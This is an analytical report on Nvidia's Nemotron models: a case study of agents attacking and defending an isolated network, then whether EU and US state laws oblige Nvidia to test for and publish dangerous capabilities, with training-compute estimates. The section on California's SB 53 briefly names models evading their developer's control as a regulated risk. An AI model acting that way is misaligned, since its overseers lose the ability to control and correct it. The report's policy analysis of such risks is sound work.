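Estimates of cyber risk based on general ability will become less reliable because Nvidia and its partners are training Nemotron models for security work. When Nvidia released Ultra, CrowdStrike and Palantir were adopting it for long-running agents in cybersecurity and other business operations, according to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*. ReversingLabs and Veracode have since joined CrowdStrike in the Nemotron Coalition to improve the models' performance on cybersecurity tasks.

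Nvidia's *Building an Adaptive Agentic Cybersecurity System with NVIDIA Nemotron* describes a test in an isolated network modelled on the company's own infrastructure. One set of agents carried out attacks and another wrote rules for detecting them, with Ultra directing the defence. With standard agent software, 16.5% of its rules caught the recorded attack. Nvidia and CrowdStrike then added better tools, automatic checks and a version of Nemotron 3 Super that CrowdStrike had trained on security data, which raised the figure to 41.9%. They tried the improved system's 11 successful rules on eight new attacks, and five of the rules caught at least one. The test covered a single family of attacks, and Nvidia calls it a case study rather than a benchmark.

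The gain did not require a new base model. Attackers can also write better tools and train a specialist model, so a hacking score for Ultra in default software would understate what a skilled group could do with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls the use of language models for cybersecurity "inherently dual use".

Nvidia reports no score for the attacking agents and doesn't name the model that drove them. It does have the network, the attack software and a set of milestones for tracking how far an attack gets. Nvidia could use these with a Nemotron model as the attacker to get the cyber result that Ultra lacks.

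## Does any law require Nvidia to test or to publish?

Nvidia probably has no legal duty to test Nemotron 3 Ultra for dangerous capabilities, or to publish the results if it does. The EU and some US states have laws that could require this, but their strictest rules apply only to models above a training-compute threshold, and Ultra appears to be below it. Nemotron-4 340B is above the EU's threshold, and a larger Nemotron 4 could be too.

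### Two levels of duty in the EU

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Uploading a model's weights to a public website counts as putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

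The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, which enforces these rules
- give documentation to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere

None of these requires a dangerous-capability test. The technical documentation must cover how the developer tested the model and what it found, but the developer shows this to the AI Office on request and doesn't have to publish it.

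Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and don't have to appoint a representative. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and share the model without paying, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. Ultra's OpenMDW-1.1 licence appears to meet the licensing condition, and Nvidia can still sell optional support without losing the exemption. So Nvidia may not have to keep even its ordinary test results ready for the AI Office.

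The exemption is based on the idea that open release already makes a model transparent. That is reasonable for the architecture, which anyone can inspect, but less so for dangerous capabilities, which nobody can identify from the weights without running tests.

The second level covers models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs here if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties, but the Commission's list of them doesn't include publishing the test results.

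The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to this group, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Nvidia's annual revenue exceeds $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be more than $6 billion. For an open-weight model like Ultra, the power to evaluate is more useful than the power to recall, because officials could run the tests that Nvidia hasn't reported.

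### Nvidia did not sign the Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the code and lists its signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Nvidia isn't on the list. The Commission warns that new signatories may not appear immediately, but in its public summary of training content for Nemotron 3 and 3.5, Nvidia answers "No" to the question of whether it has signed.

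Nvidia can legally decline to sign the code, but it then has to show compliance in some other way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's, and it may get more requests for information. The safety chapter is written for models with systemic risk, so signing wouldn't by itself have obliged Nvidia to test Ultra. Companies without such models can still sign and implement that chapter voluntarily.

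In its training summary, Nvidia names itself as the provider and states that Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra are not modifications of an earlier general-purpose model. It therefore can't easily argue that an upstream developer is responsible for them.

It also names a German subsidiary as Nvidia's EU representative. An open-source developer normally needs one only for a model with systemic risk, but Nvidia names the same representative for a 12B vision model from October 2025. The naming is therefore probably routine and not an admission that Ultra has systemic risk, which the summary doesn't discuss.

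In the summary, Nvidia says its filters were designed to reduce weapons and criminal-planning content in the training data. It also says it runs benchmarks and red-team tests after training to find safety gaps in "world generation, reasoning, audio, and action tasks". Ultra is a text model that doesn't generate worlds or audio, so Nvidia may have reused a passage about other products. The summary gives no results.

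### Counting Ultra's training compute

For large language models that use all of their parameters on every token, the European Commission suggests a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 consists of roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Ultra uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token, so the sensible adaptation is to count those. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives 20 trillion tokens for pretraining, which makes

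6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 550 billion parameters would give 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and put Ultra far over the threshold, but that count would include operations that Nvidia's chips never performed.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Pretraining tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340B | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 184% |
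| Nemotron Nano 2 (12B) | 12B | 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12B | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55B | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 379% |

These estimates cover only pretraining. The Commission also counts toward the legal total the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating non-public synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. It doesn't count compute used to generate public synthetic data, run safety tests or failed experiments, or train reward models and the teacher models used in distillation.

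Ultra has about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to spare. Synthetic data probably used very little of that. Even if the 12B Mistral model had written all 415.8 billion tokens of the largest synthetic dataset, the cost would have been

2 × 12 billion × 415.8 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 0.3% of the remaining room, and it wouldn't count at all if Nvidia has made the text public.

Post-training compute is harder to estimate. To reach the threshold, Nvidia would have had to train Ultra on about 10 trillion more tokens, half as many as it used in pretraining. That seems unlikely, though reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute, and the compute the teacher models used to score Ultra's answers probably counts too. The training summary gives data sizes in broad bands and no compute figure, so it doesn't show whether Ultra reached the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the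 true figure, and Ultra's pretraining would stay below the threshold even if the estimate were 30% too low.

The rule has a gap because it leaves out the teachers' training. If a company kept a very large model private and released a smaller one that had learned from it, the rule would count only the smaller model's own training and any unpublished text the large model wrote for it.

The compute threshold could change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, from an internal note seen by MLex, that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold. A higher threshold could take Nemotron-4 340B out of the strict group, and a lower one could bring Ultra in.

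### Nemotron-4 340B has until August 2027

Nemotron-4 340B uses all of its parameters on every token, so the Commission's formula applies to it directly. The result, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well above the threshold.

Nvidia released the model in June 2024, before the Act entered into force and more than a year before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The duties still apply, but the European Commission gives developers of models already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply.

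Nvidia wouldn't necessarily have to run weapons tests by then. A developer can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it, but it has to prove this. The Commission asks for evidence such as benchmark results and won't accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the group. Nvidia would have a strong case, since the 340B model trailed GPT-4 on coding in 2024 and newer open models are far better. If the Commission agreed, Nvidia would have shown that the model was behind the frontier, but not how much it could help an attacker.

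### When a modified model becomes Nvidia's responsibility

The Llama-Nemotron models raise a different legal question, because Meta trained the original weights. Whatever Nvidia ought to test on ethical grounds, the EU duties fall on the model's "provider". A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it causes a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the European Commission looks at whether

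compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

A third of the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia repaired the compressed 253B Ultra by training it on 153 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if Nvidia also fine-tuned Ultra on all 33 million examples in the family's data, at a generous 10,000 tokens each, the total would be only about 2% of Meta's compute. To become the provider by this measure, Nvidia would have had to train Ultra on more than 8 trillion tokens, over half as many as Meta used for pretraining.

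So Nvidia is probably not the provider of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Meta is the provider of the original model, but the Commission limits a provider's continuing duties to development done by that provider or on its behalf, which wouldn't include Nvidia's work. It is possible that nobody has a duty to test the modified version.

The one-third compute threshold is a poor guide in this case. The European Commission chose it because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but Ultra's large gain in science took only a small fraction of that compute. A regulator could cite this gain to argue that Nvidia is the provider anyway, since the Commission calls the threshold "indicative" in its guidelines. In its FAQ, however, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one-third, and Nvidia could reasonably rely on that sentence.

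If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The lower threshold would probably apply to a small model such as Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which Nvidia built from Gemma 3. That model has 4.3 billion parameters, so Nvidia would have to train it on about 1.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is implausible for a model that only screens text.

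These rules may have changed since 2025. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission published the ones described here. The date could be an error, or there could be a newer version.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses more on publication than on particular tests. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nvidia easily meets the revenue condition, so whether these rules apply to Nemotron depends on how much compute was used to train it.

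A developer above both limits must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The risks include expert-level help with CBRN weapons, serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The law doesn't require a specific benchmark or an uplift trial, and developers can withhold some details, such as trade secrets.

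If SB 53 covered Ultra, Nvidia would have to add a section to the model's release documents. It would probably also have to revise its Frontier AI Risk Assessment, which covers CBRN and cyber but not loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's approach, with the same compute threshold but a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. If Illinois's SB 315 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same calculation applies to Nemotron there.

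| Rule | Compute threshold | Testing | Publication | Applies to Ultra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ (a guide) | No dangerous-capability test | Summary of training content | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ (a presumption) | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | No listed duty to publish results | Probably not |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Assessment under the developer's own framework | Framework and summary of results | No |
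| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California | Similar to California | No |

Ultra's pretraining compute was about 6.6% of the state threshold. Even Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is well below that threshold.

### What a larger Nemotron 4 could change

Nvidia could cross the EU's threshold with a run only about 1.5 times the size of Ultra's. For example, a model that used 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would take

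6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, may not come close to the compute threshold. A model with about as much compute as Nemotron 3 Super would need more than five times as much to reach it. A successor to Ultra is more likely to do so.

Nvidia would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That could be before training ends, because companies plan large runs in advance. Nvidia would also lose the open-source exemptions. Unless it persuaded the Commission that the model was well behind the most advanced ones, it would have to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could ask for the evaluation results, but the public might not see them.

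The state laws would require a published summary of the results, but Nvidia is much further from their threshold. To reach it, Nvidia would have to train, for example, a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token on 34 trillion tokens, about nine times Ultra's active parameters and 1.7 times its training data.
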